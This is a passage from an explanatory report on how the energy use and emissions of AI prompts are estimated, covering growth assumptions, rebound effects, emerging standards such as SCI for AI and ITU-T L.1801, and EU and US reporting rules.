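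Assumptions about growth can also affect a total more than assumptions about energy. Jegham and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o used 392 to 463 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than 35,000 US homes use in a year. They start from 700 million prompts a day and assume 20 percent growth a month until May, then slower growth, for a total of 772 billion prompts. With no growth, the total would be about 256 billion prompts, which would use a third of the electricity. This threefold difference is larger than the difference between any two energy figures in the first table.

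Using less energy per prompt may lead people to send more prompts. People use AI more when answers are cheaper or faster, which economists call a rebound effect. When the extra use outweighs the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox. Jegham and colleagues argue that AI follows this pattern. Their evidence shows that use is growing quickly, but not how much of the growth comes from efficiency. Better models, new features and free access also attract users, and some of that growth would have happened even if servers had not become more efficient.

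### Standards for AI footprints

Several standards bodies are trying to make AI footprints comparable. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026) lists dozens of published and planned documents. The table shows those closest to a per-prompt figure, plus two EU laws, with the latest recorded status of each.

| Document | Status | Boundary | Comparable figure per prompt? |
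|---|---|---|---|
| SCI for AI | Ratified in late 2025; submission to ISO planned for mid-2026 | Emissions from electricity and hardware, with use and development scored separately | Partly: per token, without water |
| AFNOR SPEC 2314 | Published, voluntary; Mistral used it in 2025 | Environmental impact of AI, including hardware in Mistral's case | Not by itself |
| ITU-T L.1801 | In force since February 2026 | Life cycle of an AI system | Only if studies choose the same unit and data |
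| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Published July 2025 | Overview of the life cycle | No |
| prEN 18287 | European draft, tentatively due in 2026 | Life cycle of AI systems and services | Possibly, depending on the final text |
| IEEE P7100 | Draft, tentatively due in 2026 | Environmental impacts of AI systems | Possibly, depending on the final text |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | In application since August 2025; Act amended July 2026 | Energy consumption of a model | No |
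| EU data-centre reporting | Annual since 2024 | Energy and water of a whole site | No |

SCI for AI comes closest. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives its formula:

Score = (E × I + M) ÷ R

E is the energy used, including by idle reserved machines. I is the emission factor of the local grid, and M is the share of hardware emissions. R is the functional unit, which is one token for language models and one completed workflow for agents. Companies can't lower the score by buying offsets. For Gemini, a score on this basis would start from about the 0.093 grams rather than the 0.033.

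Dividing emissions by tokens can make prompts with long inputs look better, because the tokens "processed" appear to include the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a short GPT-4o prompt with 400 tokens in total causes 0.15 grams of emissions, or 0.37 milligrams per token. They estimate that a long one with 11,500 tokens causes 1.0 gram, almost seven times as much, but only 0.09 milligrams per token.

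Training is also hard to include. Developers score it separately, and can express that score per training token, per parameter or per calculation. A reader can't add any of these to a score per output token without knowing how many tokens the model will output in its lifetime.

The Green Software Foundation also acknowledges that companies calculate their own scores without needing an outside check, that manufacturers rarely publish hardware data, and that the choice between average and marginal grid emissions can change the result considerably. The foundation's underlying method for software is already an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, but the extension for AI is not. Submission to ISO was due in the second quarter of 2026, according to the timeline in *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*, and the project's listed status is still "ratified".

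AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, or SPEC 2314, is broader and is meant for both measuring and reducing AI's environmental impact. It leaves companies a lot of freedom. Mistral could follow it without publishing an energy figure or an answer count, and a second company could follow it and produce a figure that readers couldn't compare with Mistral's.

The most important new document of 2026 is Recommendation L.1801 from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which applies the agency's existing life-cycle method to AI. Members approved it on 6 February 2026. The European standards institute ETSI has prepared an identical text, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), which reached its final draft in April.

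L.1801 includes a section on comparing AI systems, which a per-prompt ranking would need. But the ITU (2026) contents list puts the analysis of functional units in an appendix, and appendices to ITU recommendations are not binding. Two assessments could therefore both comply even if one reports per prompt and the other per token. They could also use different databases for chips or water, which may partly explain why Mistral's water figure is so high.

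ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025) is a technical report that gives an overview and potential metrics. Technical reports of this type contain no requirements. Its European counterpart, the technical report CEN/CLC/TR 18145, sets out a framework for quantifying AI's impact, according to the retailer's summary in iTeh's *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence*.

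The planned European standard prEN 18287 could be more useful. AI Standards Hub's *Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* describes it as containing a harmonised calculation method and reporting guidelines. Work began in 2024, and the coalition's February 2026 timetable listed publication for 2026, though the coalition warned that all the dates were uncertain. IEEE, the engineers' association, planned its own measurement standard for the same year. The ITU plans guidance for 2027 on scoring AI systems by their environmental impact.

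The Coalition for Sustainable AI wants companies to report training and use separately, and to give figures both per year and per unit of work, such as a token. It also wants training figures to cover any earlier models the developers built on. Its experts include people from Google, Hugging Face, IBM and several governments, so the proposal has support from organisations that would have to supply the data. They concede that early assessments may have to cover only greenhouse gases because data are lacking, with water and materials added later.

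### Energy reporting in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to document older ones. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

This documentation won't give the public a per-prompt figure, because developers provide it to the authorities, who keep it confidential. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers report the energy used for training and, where applicable, for answering prompts. They can claim an exemption if their computing supplier hasn't given them critical information. The law doesn't set a method of measurement, so one developer may count only the GPUs in the final training run while another counts the whole project.

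The Green Software Foundation points out that the law also covers energy but not emissions. A training run that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours would cause about 20 tonnes of emissions in Sweden and 700 in Poland, but its documentation would show the same energy figure in both. The foundation has an interest in this argument because it promotes its own carbon standard. It also acknowledges that energy is easier to measure and verify, and that a regulator that collects only kilowatt-hours avoids the dispute over location-based and market-based factors. Energy on a fixed boundary would be the better measure for comparing the efficiency of models, but the law sets no boundary, which is a more serious flaw than leaving out emissions.

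European standards bodies are supposed to supply a method. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to request standards from them on the energy and resource use of AI systems, and to report on progress by August 2028. The Commission has also shown interest in an energy and emissions label for AI but has not chosen a method for it.

In July 2026, *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026) amended the Act to simplify its implementation. The foundation's analysis dates from February, so developers need to check the duties and dates it describes against the amended text.

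Separate rules apply to buildings. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that supplements it, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report to a European database every year. They submit their electricity use, water use, and indicators such as PUE and WUE. The first reports were due in September 2024. The Commission publishes the results only as totals and averages for countries and the EU.

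Those averages help researchers who have to guess a PUE or WUE for a European site. They can't show how much of a building's electricity went to AI, let alone to one model, because the operator of a rented data centre often doesn't know what its customers' servers are doing. Calculating a per-prompt figure requires data from both the building's operator and the company that runs the model, and no EU rule requires them to combine their data.

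The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. In March 2026 Senator Markey and Representative Beyer introduced a bill that would require data centres to report their environmental and energy impacts, according to Fowler and colleagues. California already requires large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. Like the European building rules, the bill and the California law apply to organisations or sites, so AI companies could comply fully without publishing the energy use of a single prompt.
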